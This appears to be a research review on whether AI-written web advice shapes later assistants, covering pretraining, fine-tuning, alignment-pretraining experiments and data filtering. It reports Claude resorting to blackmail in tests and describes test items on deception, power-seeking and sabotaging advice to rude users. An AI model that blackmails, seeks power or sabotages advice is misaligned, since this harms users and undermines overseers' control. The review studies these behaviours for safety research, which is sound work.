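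### Where sameness comes from

The best evidence for an origin in pretraining concerns models' tendency to give similar answers. Fortier and colleagues repeated the 100-question test from *Artificial Hivemind* at each stage of post-training, on Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers to the same question was already above 0.7 for most questions. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and the questions that produced the most similar answers stayed largely the same.

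That leaves open whether fine-tuning created the sameness or revealed it. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test, yet for most of those topics the resulting model used certain metaphors clearly more often than others, such as comparing time to a river.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the training set and counted how often the model used the same comparison:

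| Metaphor added once to the training data | Share of the model's metaphors that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48–92%, depending on the topic |
| Its sixth most common choice | 1–12% |
| An implausible food comparison, such as time as a sandwich | Failed to take hold |

After training on the sandwich metaphor, the model still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen a preference but not introduce one.

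Their follow-up weakens the second half of that conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies. Seven copies are about 0.7 percent of such a small set. The same share of Tülu 3's fine-tuning set would be more than 6,000 examples, but a habit common to most model-written answers could easily appear that often. The experiment shows that a single odd example has little effect, but fine-tuning might still teach a model to end every answer with "it depends on your situation".

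The researchers also found that base models, without any fine-tuning, already had strong favourites among metaphors, and that the opening words of a typical assistant were enough to bring them out. When they asked Llama 3.1 to complete a metaphor about time, its comparisons varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87 percent of its metaphors used a river. Under the same prompt, the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their answers, respectively.

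These base models were almost certainly trained on some AI-written text, since their developers released all three well after ChatGPT, and Olmo 3's mid-training included instruction data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to repeat itself because its training data contained more assistant-like text. If so, some of the sameness they attribute to pretraining could come from text written by earlier models.

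People compared time to a river long before chatbots existed, so chatbot text isn't needed to explain the metaphors. Fortier and colleagues did not analyze the pretraining data in detail, and a preliminary check found that word frequency alone did not predict which comparisons a model preferred. A cleaner test would repeat the experiment with base models trained only on text from before November 2022, and would ask them for advice. Advice should be tested directly because a good answer about burnout depends on the person's job, health and savings, while a metaphor for time needs only a familiar image.

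Some older evidence suggests that base models can be sycophantic without being trained on chatbot text. Yao and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions. Those models predate ChatGPT, so AI-written web pages can't explain the result. A later rerun of some of the same questions on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, so not all base models had this tendency.

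### Characters already in the base model

A base model may also contain the characters that an assistant later draws on. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had Olmo 3 checkpoints write about a character called Alex, whom some prompts described as sycophantic and others as the opposite. They calculated a direction for sycophancy from the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt. Adding that direction to the model's activity as it wrote made its text more sycophantic.

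Olmo 3 had a usable representation of a flatterer after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still affected the finished assistant. Preference training weakened this effect but did not remove it. The main results also held for Apertus.

But a model that can portray a flatterer does not necessarily behave like one by default. The base model's flattery also differed from a typical assistant's. It rarely included emotional validation, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that validation rises later in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts may explain some of this difference.

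Lu and colleagues took the direction in activation space that marks assistant-like behaviour in finished models and added it to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly" and "kind" became more common. Post-training appears to build on these human types and add further associations, such as being an AI. AI-written wellness pages might therefore affect an assistant's manner by changing how therapists sound on the web, but nobody has tested this.

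### Does fine-tuning reveal habits or create them?

Comparing checkpoints shows when a habit appears, but it can't show whether the model learned the habit from the example answers in fine-tuning or already had it before fine-tuning revealed it. Experiments that hold one training stage fixed and change the other are more informative, and two of them reached different results.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two datasets, then asked them 550 questions on divisive subjects such as immigration and abortion. In WildChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5 in this experiment, about 72 percent of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67 percent took a supportive position. The models picked up the stance of whichever dataset they were trained on. For the smaller Llama model, the probability of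 a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and by 1 point with Alpaca. Most of the change with WildChat came in the first tenth of training.

Ordinary preference training usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in length or tone, so they provided little signal for changing the model's stances. Even so, one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. DPO shifted the models' stances substantially when the researchers built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it.

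In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two base models, an earlier OLMo and Google's T5. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90 percent survival rate" to one with a "10 percent mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. A check on Llama 2 and Mistral models supported this. Fine-tuning still changed the size of some biases.

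The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of behaviour. Whether an answer takes sides on immigration is easy to see, and thousands of fine-tuning examples can demonstrate it directly. Such examples rarely demonstrate how to weigh a survival rate against a mortality rate, so the base model's tendency is more likely to persist. The base models that Itzhak and colleagues compared differed in design as well as training text, so their result doesn't show that the text caused the biases.

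Most advice norms look more like the first kind, because sympathy, vagueness and referrals to a professional are all visible in example answers. The stage-by-stage scores from Yang and colleagues support this. Indirectness ranged from 37 to 59 percent across the three base models, but only from 88 to 91 percent after fine-tuning. If the base models' differences had carried over, the range should have stayed wider. Three families are too few to estimate s, and scores near 90 percent have little room to differ, but the pattern suggests that s is small for indirectness.

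The web probably has more influence on habits that fine-tuning examples seldom correct. Accepting the asker's assumptions may be one such habit, since base models already do it and fine-tuning barely changes it. Favouring the same few recommendations may be another. If most web pages about burnout suggest negotiating the workload first, a base model could learn to favour that suggestion, and a handful of similar fine-tuning answers could then strengthen the preference, as happened with the river.

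Preference training may still be the original source of some habits that appear during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues note that the commercial models that wrote much of the fine-tuning data had already been through preference training. They could not trace that influence because the companies don't publish their training data.

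## Can documents in the training data change how the finished assistant behaves?

To show that a particular kind of text causes a habit, researchers have to change that text and keep the rest of training the same. Several teams have done this, and adding or removing documents changed how models behaved, in some cases even after post-training. But the teams wrote most of these documents for the experiments, often about AI systems facing a temptation, and nobody appears to have tested ordinary advice pages this way.

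After Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The company offered this explanation after the fact, but the general idea that web text can shape an assistant's behaviour can be tested.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in mid-training. The first model's data was ordinary. For the second, the team removed the roughly 9 percent of pretraining data that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as sinister, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth had the ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents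 in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

The documents were written as news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, on subjects such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The team wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the rest, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

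| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents showing bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents showing good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

In the base models, the good examples had by far the largest effect, and it spread to questions those examples did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not spread.

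The model trained without AI-related text is the most relevant to the web, because most of the text it lacked was not written for an experiment. Leaving that text out lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. Ordinary web text can therefore influence how a base model predicts an AI assistant will act, although the filter was a crude list of terms and may have removed other material too.

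Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the model with good examples 9 percent. The gap between them was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training, so roughly 70 percent of it remained. That would put s in the advice loop arithmetic at about 0.7, though the prompts used before and after post-training were not identical.

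The model trained with bad examples was the worst of the four base models, but after post-training it chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary data. The effect of the bad examples had reversed, which a single value of s between 0 and 1 cannot describe. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. If the same were true of advice, a web full of empty hedging could help a developer train hedging away.

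The timing of the documents mattered too. The team also trained models with the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra stage covering the last 1 percent of training. In base models, adding the documents late produced the largest changes. After post-training, the model given good examples throughout chose badly 13.2 percent of the time. The model given them only in the last stage did so 15.2 percent of the time, even though it had about a tenth as many examples. Some models given bad examples late stayed worse than the baseline after post-training, but the one given them throughout did not.

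For web advice, this suggests that an article influences a model more if a developer selects it for mid-training than if it appears among the trillions of tokens used in early pretraining. Quality classifiers that favour tidy, encyclopedic prose could therefore both let AI-written pages into the training data and promote them to mid-training, where they have more influence. This is an inference, since Tice and colleagues did not vary the quality of the documents.

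### A larger model and more realistic tests

The strongest evidence against a lasting effect comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents showing good behaviour and another on 230,000 showing bad behaviour, and left a third unchanged. All three then received the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

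On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The model trained on bad examples did better on one of the other two, a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, law and economics. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

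Both models trained on documents matched or beat the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making AI alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. If the same is true of advice, articles about burnout could make a model give more weight to burnout without teaching it what they recommend. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and that the effects of documents added earlier in training might last longer.

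Other kinds of documents have had broader effects. Anthropic reports that three kinds of training material improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like them: documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's written statement of the values Claude should have; stories about AIs behaving admirably; and conversations in which Claude advised a user in a difficult ethical situation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

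So models with identical fine-tuning can still behave differently. But a developer who writes documents about a specification is trying to teach the model something, and explains it at length. The owner of a wellness site isn't writing to teach a model, and an article on insomnia rarely includes the reasons for its hedging.

### Stories about people who give advice

The experiments closest to personal advice are in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which tested whether an assistant picks up traits from human characters in fiction. In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip or making a decision about a child. The helper gives good advice throughout most of the stories, but in some the other person insults the helper, who then slips harmful suggestions into advice that still sounds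 friendly.

An automated tester then chatted with the model about medical, financial, cooking and home-safety problems that did not appear in the stories. When 100 of the 6,000 stories (1.7 percent) included sabotage, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the assistant gave sensible advice until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

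A model can also pick up an attitude that no character expresses in words. In a second experiment, the helpers always gave correct advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described their fingers either going eagerly to the keyboard or hesitating. The researchers then asked the assistant to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. Its probability of choosing the spreadsheet was 66 percent after the eager stories, 43 percent after neutral ones, and 16 percent after the reluctant ones.

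The assistant copied some characters more than others. The researchers built sets of 8,000 stories, half about a helpful, polite character and half about a rival type. They gave each type its own odd habit, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something, so they could tell which type the assistant later copied. It copied the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and a dismissive character's in about 10 percent. When the rival was a polite person asking for help, the rates were closer, at 30 and 20 percent. The assistant copied helpers with items from elite universities, such as a mug, 49.6 percent of the time and those with items from less prestigious ones 21.7 percent, although the stories were otherwise generated in the same way.

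AI-written articles tend to sound polite, knowledgeable and eager to help, much like the assistant itself, while popular forum comments are often blunt. If assistants learn more from text that resembles them, AI-written advice might influence later models more than its share of the text would suggest. This is an inference that nobody has tested. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that each AI-written page had w times the influence of a human-written one. Its effective share would then be

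effective share = wα / (wα + 1 − α)

With an AI-written share α of 24 percent, the effective share would be 32 percent if w were 1.5, the ratio between helpers and help-seekers in the experiment. It would be 61 percent if w were 5, the ratio between helpful and dismissive characters. Those ratios come from stories about bees and crows, so these effective shares would apply to advice only if similar ratios held there.

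In preliminary experiments from the same work, stories about AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans did, which counts against the inference. Resemblance to the assistant seems to depend on manner and role, so a patient leaflet written by a nurse might have as much influence as one written by a chatbot. If so, all polite, expert-sounding advice would get the extra weight, and AI-written advice would benefit only because so much of it sounds that way.

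The experiment also made it easy for the stories to have an effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on them after it had been through post-training, so no later stage could remove their effect. When the researchers repeated the comparison of character types on a base model, helpful characters again had more influence on a helpful persona. But the transfer was substantially weaker when they mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

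### Comments in the assistant's own voice

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested the effect of the assistant's own voice more directly. They had a model write first-person comments on about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining set, judging the preceding text against a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.5 percent to the training text.

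The team trained four models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in mid-training, one in both stages and one in neither. All four then had the same fine-tuning. One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that results in the trial of a life-saving drug were invented, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug.

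The model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. Adding the same comments only in mid-training produced no such improvement. However, late comments worked at least as well for helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. This partly conflicts with Tice and colleagues' findings on timing, and the best time to add a document may depend on what it is meant to change. Changing broad values may take repeated exposure throughout pretraining, which is also how a model encounters most web advice.

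A smaller test gives the clearest sign that something learned in pretraining can reach the assistant. The constitution has numbered articles, and the comments often cite them. For five of these articles, the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited the article, then fine-tuned the models on the rest. The model with comments from the start still cited the missing articles, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never cited them.

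But the effect on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers expressed the same values as the comments, in a similar style. It disappeared when the team used the original answers from public datasets instead. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant to the persona in the pretraining text.

Advice may often meet that condition. Models write many web articles and much of the fine-tuning data, so the two are likely to have a similar tone. If an assistant then gave advice in that tone, it would be hard to tell whether the habit came from the web articles, because the fine-tuning answers alone could have produced it.

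The first-person voice also seemed to matter, because third-person comments did little to help a set of smaller models follow the constitution. That fits the idea that text in an assistant's voice has extra influence, although Tice's documents were mostly third-person and changed behaviour a great deal. The models often hedged or refused when they answered freely, so the researchers measured values by comparing the probabilities a model gave to fixed options, a method that can't measure how a model hedges.

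### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The experiments described so far all used text in which a reader could find the trait, or at least a hint of it. A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They deleted anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

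The effect has also appeared in prose, which is much closer to web articles than lists of numbers are. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, asked a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers strictly filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the result with a Llama 3.1 model that preferred tigers.

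If this happened on the web, a model could rewrite a nurse's page on back pain without adding any hedges and still pass on its own advice-giving habits to models later trained on that page, and nobody could find the problem by reading it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect occurs on that scale. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as developers do in pretraining. It also depended on using the same prompt in training and testing. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. The Qwen model then mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent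 of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only about 13 percent when tested with no prompt. With Qwen's own default prompt in both training and testing, the highest figure was 50 percent.

Nief and colleagues found that number lists had no effect in Llama 3.1, the same model family in which paraphrases passed on the tiger preference, so prose may carry traits more reliably than numbers do. But the student in these experiments is usually a copy or close relative of the teacher, whereas a new model starts pretraining from random parameters, on text by many unrelated models and people. Subliminal learning is therefore a more serious concern when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from its close relatives than when the developer trains a new model on web pages. Web advice is more likely to influence later models through habits that readers can see.

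### From these experiments to ordinary advice

AI-written web text could change the finished assistant even if it affects only pretraining, because the same post-training can produce a different assistant when it starts from a different base model, as it did in Tice's experiment. Dolezal and colleagues expect such text to affect pretraining but think that post-training "will likely not be impacted", because developers mostly generate new data for it or use data from training environments. Few fine-tuning answers do come straight from a web crawl, but models write most of the newly generated data, and those models may already have the habit.

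Their conclusion could still hold for the most visible parts of advice. Post-training in Tice's experiment did little to target the tested behaviour. The team notes that its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Fine-tuning answers, by contrast, demonstrate tone directly, and the scores from Yang and colleagues suggest that they largely override the base model's tone. Tice's 70 percent survival rate is therefore probably too high for hedging or sympathy. It may be a better guide for habits that fine-tuning seldom addresses, such as which option a model suggests first.

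The documents also match the test more closely than advice pages would. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each question and each kind of behaviour, all depicting the same choice. The equivalent would be 2,800 articles on quitting a job for one's health, all making the same recommendation. The web could well have that many on a popular question, but it would also have human-written articles that recommend other things. On a rare illness or a local tenancy rule, there might be only a handful.

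The total amount of text is less of an obstacle. If 24 percent of pages are AI-written and one in twenty of those gives advice, AI-written advice makes up 1.2 percent of pages, slightly more than the share of documents that Tice and colleagues added. (The one in twenty is invented, since nobody has measured it.)

It is also unclear whether the effects would be larger or smaller in today's leading models. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, the benefit of early comments grew with scale. On the moral dilemmas, early comments beat late ones by about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points in the larger model. In OpenAI's larger model, most of the effect of Tice's documents disappeared on tests that didn't resemble the documents. The two experiments used different documents, added them at different times and followed them with different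 post-training, so we can't tell from these results how size changes the effect.

### Models trained on older and newer crawls

We found no experiment that varied the amount of AI-written advice in pretraining data and then measured the finished model's advice, hedging or tone. The closest experiments trained separate models on web text from different years, which is a natural way to compare the web before and after ChatGPT.

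In 2024, Hugging Face trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters, two on each of the 96 crawls in FineWeb. It also counted how often phrases common in ChatGPT's writing, including "delve" and "it's important to note", appeared in each crawl. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Models trained on the newest crawls did well on standard benchmarks, so the AI text had not done drastic harm. Hugging Face cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs. It did not report whether models trained on newer crawls used "it's important to note" more often, which would have been a simple first test of whether a habit of AI writing had spread to them.

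In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web datasets, one of which runs to 2025. They measured how well each model predicted text from every other year. Models did best on text from years close to their own, and worse on later text than on earlier text. This supports one link in the suspected loop, since base models do follow changes in how the web is written. But the researchers measured only prediction error, which doesn't show whether a model trained on the 2025 web would give different advice from one trained on the 2021 web.

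Even if someone asked both models for advice, it would be hard to know what caused any difference in their answers. Thomas and colleagues found that web text had been changing steadily since 2013, long before ChatGPT, as documents grew longer and more compressible and the mix of subjects shifted. Some changes came from the crawler, which began to cover many more sites in 2017. AI-written text may have sped up the recent changes, but a comparison between years cannot separate its effect from those of other causes.

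Another experiment varied the style of the text instead of its age. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), Datology AI changed the share of conversational text in training sets of 20 billion tokens. More conversational text improved the models' accuracy modestly, with diminishing returns. The researchers were trying to improve benchmark scores, which don't show whether the models also began to sound more like the people or chatbots in those conversations.

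## What can developers do about it?

Developers can intervene at every stage of training, from choosing which pages a model learns from to writing down how the finished assistant should behave. They have better evidence for changing how sure a model sounds late in training than for removing AI-written advice from web data. Making the advice more varied is harder, because much of the sameness may already be in the base model.

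### Filtering out AI-written pages

The most obvious remedy is to run a detector over the crawl and drop whatever it flags. Suppose 24 percent of the advice in a crawl is AI-written, and the detector catches 80 percent of it while wrongly flagging 2 percent of human writing. Filtering then reduces the AI-written share to 6 percent. If the detector catches only 20 percent of the AI-written advice, because most of it comes from models too new for the detector to recognise, the share falls only to about 20 percent. In the additive version of the advice loop, the example habit settled at 39 percent without a filter. It would settle at 32 percent with the first detector and 38 percent with the second.

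Good detectors are expensive to run on billions of documents. Checking the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2-Horizon team sorted would cost about $1.6 million with Binoculars and over $500 million with commercial Pangram, before any discount. These estimates use the prices He and Govindan reported and assume those prices cover 15 pages per site. Binoculars is the affordable option, but it is the one that misses text from the newest models, so the AI text left in the data would come mostly from those models.

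A developer can also use detector scores without deleting anything. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a small detector and adjusted its scores to make them less overconfident. They used those scores to resample the training data, so that text likely to be human was picked more often. This prevented collapse over repeated rounds of training, and improved the models when the data contained enough human text. They tested the method by fine-tuning two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. Text from current assistants would probably be harder to recognise.

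Developers can also judge text in batches, so that errors on single pages partly cancel out. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores each batch by how far it differs from a reference sample that predates widespread AI writing. The score combines three signs of AI text: a narrow vocabulary, few rare phrases, and unusually close agreement among three small language models about how predictable each text is. Developers would remove the highest-scoring batches until the score for the whole collection looked normal.

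Human-written legal and clinical text is repetitive, so a careless filter could remove the tenancy guides and drug leaflets that people most need. With a simple cut-off, the method flagged clean text four times as often as intended, though better calibration largely fixed this. Myakala and colleagues also could not show that removing AI text helps, because at their small scale the AI text had not made models trained on it less accurate. Removing more text than was AI-written risked doing harm, and a developer who knows only that between 10 and 33 percent of English pages are AI-written would find it hard to tell how much to remove.

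Large developers may have another reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing power, models trained on raw Common Crawl would outperform models trained on filtered versions of it. For some filters, this would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. But the data came from before 2023 and probably contained little AI text, so the result applies to ordinary quality filters and doesn't show that AI-written advice is harmless.

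### Choosing pages by date and source

Developers can select pages by when and where they appeared instead of using detectors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* supports this approach with a test of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of junk pages. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's cleaning steps, 3 percent of the archived maze pages survived, and they found one such page in the released dataset. They conclude that developers can't rely on surface quality and need to check whether content is correct or where it came from.

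The simplest check is the date a page was saved, because anything Common Crawl saved before November 2022 predates ChatGPT. If half of a model's advice text came from those older crawls and half from a crawl in which 24 percent of advice was AI-written, about 12 percent of all its advice text would be AI-written.

Relying on old web crawls means losing recent knowledge, and some advice goes out of date faster than others. A 2015 forum thread about a jealous partner may be as useful as ever, while a page from the same year about tax or drug interactions could be dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to take personal advice mainly from old crawls and factual guidance from recent official pages, though nobody appears to have tested this.

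Giving more weight to forums and edited sources would also reduce the AI-written share of the training data, since detectors flag little AI text in Reddit comments or on government and university sites. But these sources have their own norms for giving advice. Users of the relationship forum that van Nuenen studied reward blunt verdicts, and publishers of official health leaflets have good reason to send readers to a doctor. A developer who gives either source much more weight is also choosing its norms for the model.

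Giving forum text extra weight might also do less than expected. If a model's writing for each platform changes mostly independently, as Kovač and colleagues found, more forum text could mainly make the model better at imitating forum posts. The results of *Story Imprinting* suggest that patient, detailed human replies would influence an assistant more than popular one-liners.

Changing the quality classifier that filters training data might be cheaper than the measures above. Some classifiers were trained with AI-written answers as examples of good text, and a developer could retrain them on human-written advice that specialists had checked. Publishers could help by labelling AI-written pages, but few do, and many site owners have no reason to start.

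### Adding better advice

A developer who can't remove AI-written advice can try to dilute it by adding advice written by people. Cutting the AI-written share from 24 to 12 percent this way means doubling the total amount of advice, with people writing all of the new text. That may be practical for a narrow subject such as insomnia, where a developer could license clinical guides and collect accounts from people who tried different treatments, but it is much less practical for everything people ask about.

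Documents that demonstrate the wanted behaviour can make up a far smaller share of the data. About 1 percent was enough in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. For advice, the documents might show an adviser who admits that a supplement may not work, says when to stop taking it, and names the people who should avoid it. OpenAI got weaker results with a larger model, which is a reason not to expect too much, and neither experiment tested personal advice.

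Such documents could also make advice even more uniform. If a developer asks one model for 100,000 examples of good advice about burnout, most may recommend negotiating the workload first. To avoid this, the developer would have to specify the range of recommendations in advance, or have people with different views write the examples.

The settings used to generate text also affect the result of training on AI output. Drayson and colleagues measured how much a model's texts repeated one another's wording. Human texts scored 43, and lower scores mean more variety. With a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely words, SmolLM2's score rose from 46 to 62 after nine rounds of training on its own output. When the model sampled from its full range of words, its score fell from 38 to 33. GPT-2's text drifted far from human writing under the same setting, so sampling from the full range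 seems safer for stronger models.

### Training a model to sound as sure as it is

Fine-tuning can address false certainty more directly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state their real confidence, and rewarded them for knowing how well they had done so. The method works as follows:

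1. The model answers a question several times and gives each sentence a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. The researchers estimate its real confidence in each sentence from how consistently its other answers agree with it. They then calculate F, the share of sentences whose stated score is close to that estimate.
3. The model predicts its own F.
4. Training favours answers with honest scores. Among those with above-average scores for honesty, it gives the most weight to answers whose F the model predicted well.
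5. A second model edits the answer, turning the scores into suitable phrases.

The extra weight in step 4 depends on

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

and the training signal for confidence is multiplied by 1 + Z. Suppose three of four sentences have accurate scores, so F is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicted 0.15, Z is only 0.64 and the multiplier is 1.64.

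The next table gives average results on ten sets of questions, where 1 means that stated and real confidence match perfectly.

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After turning scores into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them. The reinforcement learning used only 2,000 general-knowledge questions, but the gains carried over to mathematics and other subjects, and the two small models did not become less accurate. Human judges strongly preferred the small models' hedges to those from an earlier fine-tuning method, which repeated the same phrases.

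The method requires an extra round of training and a second model to edit each answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning was also better than the method at matching Llama's confidence to whether its answers were correct, as opposed to how consistently it gave them.

This difference would matter a great deal for advice, which Liu and colleagues did not test. Suppose a model recommends negotiating the workload in nine out of ten replies about burnout. The method would treat the model as about 90 percent confident and train it to sound that sure. But the model may be consistent because it learned from similar articles, in which case the training would make it sound more certain than it should. Developers would need another measure of doubt for such questions, perhaps how much experienced advisers disagree.

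### Getting more varied answers

Fortier and colleagues argue that adding variety to fine-tuning data might not directly solve sameness, because the base model's favourites persisted so strongly in their metaphor experiments. They saw similar patterns when they trained all the model's parameters and when they sampled more randomly. Asking for a less common sentence structure reduced the repetition somewhat. Developers might still succeed by repeating neglected advice often enough in the fine-tuning data, since repetition eventually worked for the sandwich metaphor.

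Prompts have only slightly increased the variety of content, both in the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected and in the essay feedback that Tan and colleagues studied. For advice, a more reliable approach might be to have the assistant present two or three different courses of action and explain who each would suit. Each person would then see the alternatives, even if everyone received the same list.

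### Written standards for advice

Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. A model may argue for one side if someone asks it to, but it shouldn't guess which side they want to hear.

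The new version also addresses how strongly a model should try to influence a user's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as "a decision the user has already made". In the burnout question, this would allow a model to warn firmly about resigning without savings while leaving the choice to the person.

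OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to express doubt whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

A developer can't tell from a ranking alone how much to reward hedging. Suppose a model earns 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right answer, 0 for not answering, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong answer. It then does best by answering confidently when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right and by not answering when it is less likely, so it never gains by hedging. If a confident wrong answer loses 6 points instead, hedging becomes the best choice when the chance of being right is between 50 and 83 percent. Both schemes follow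 the same ranking, but they would produce models that give advice very differently.

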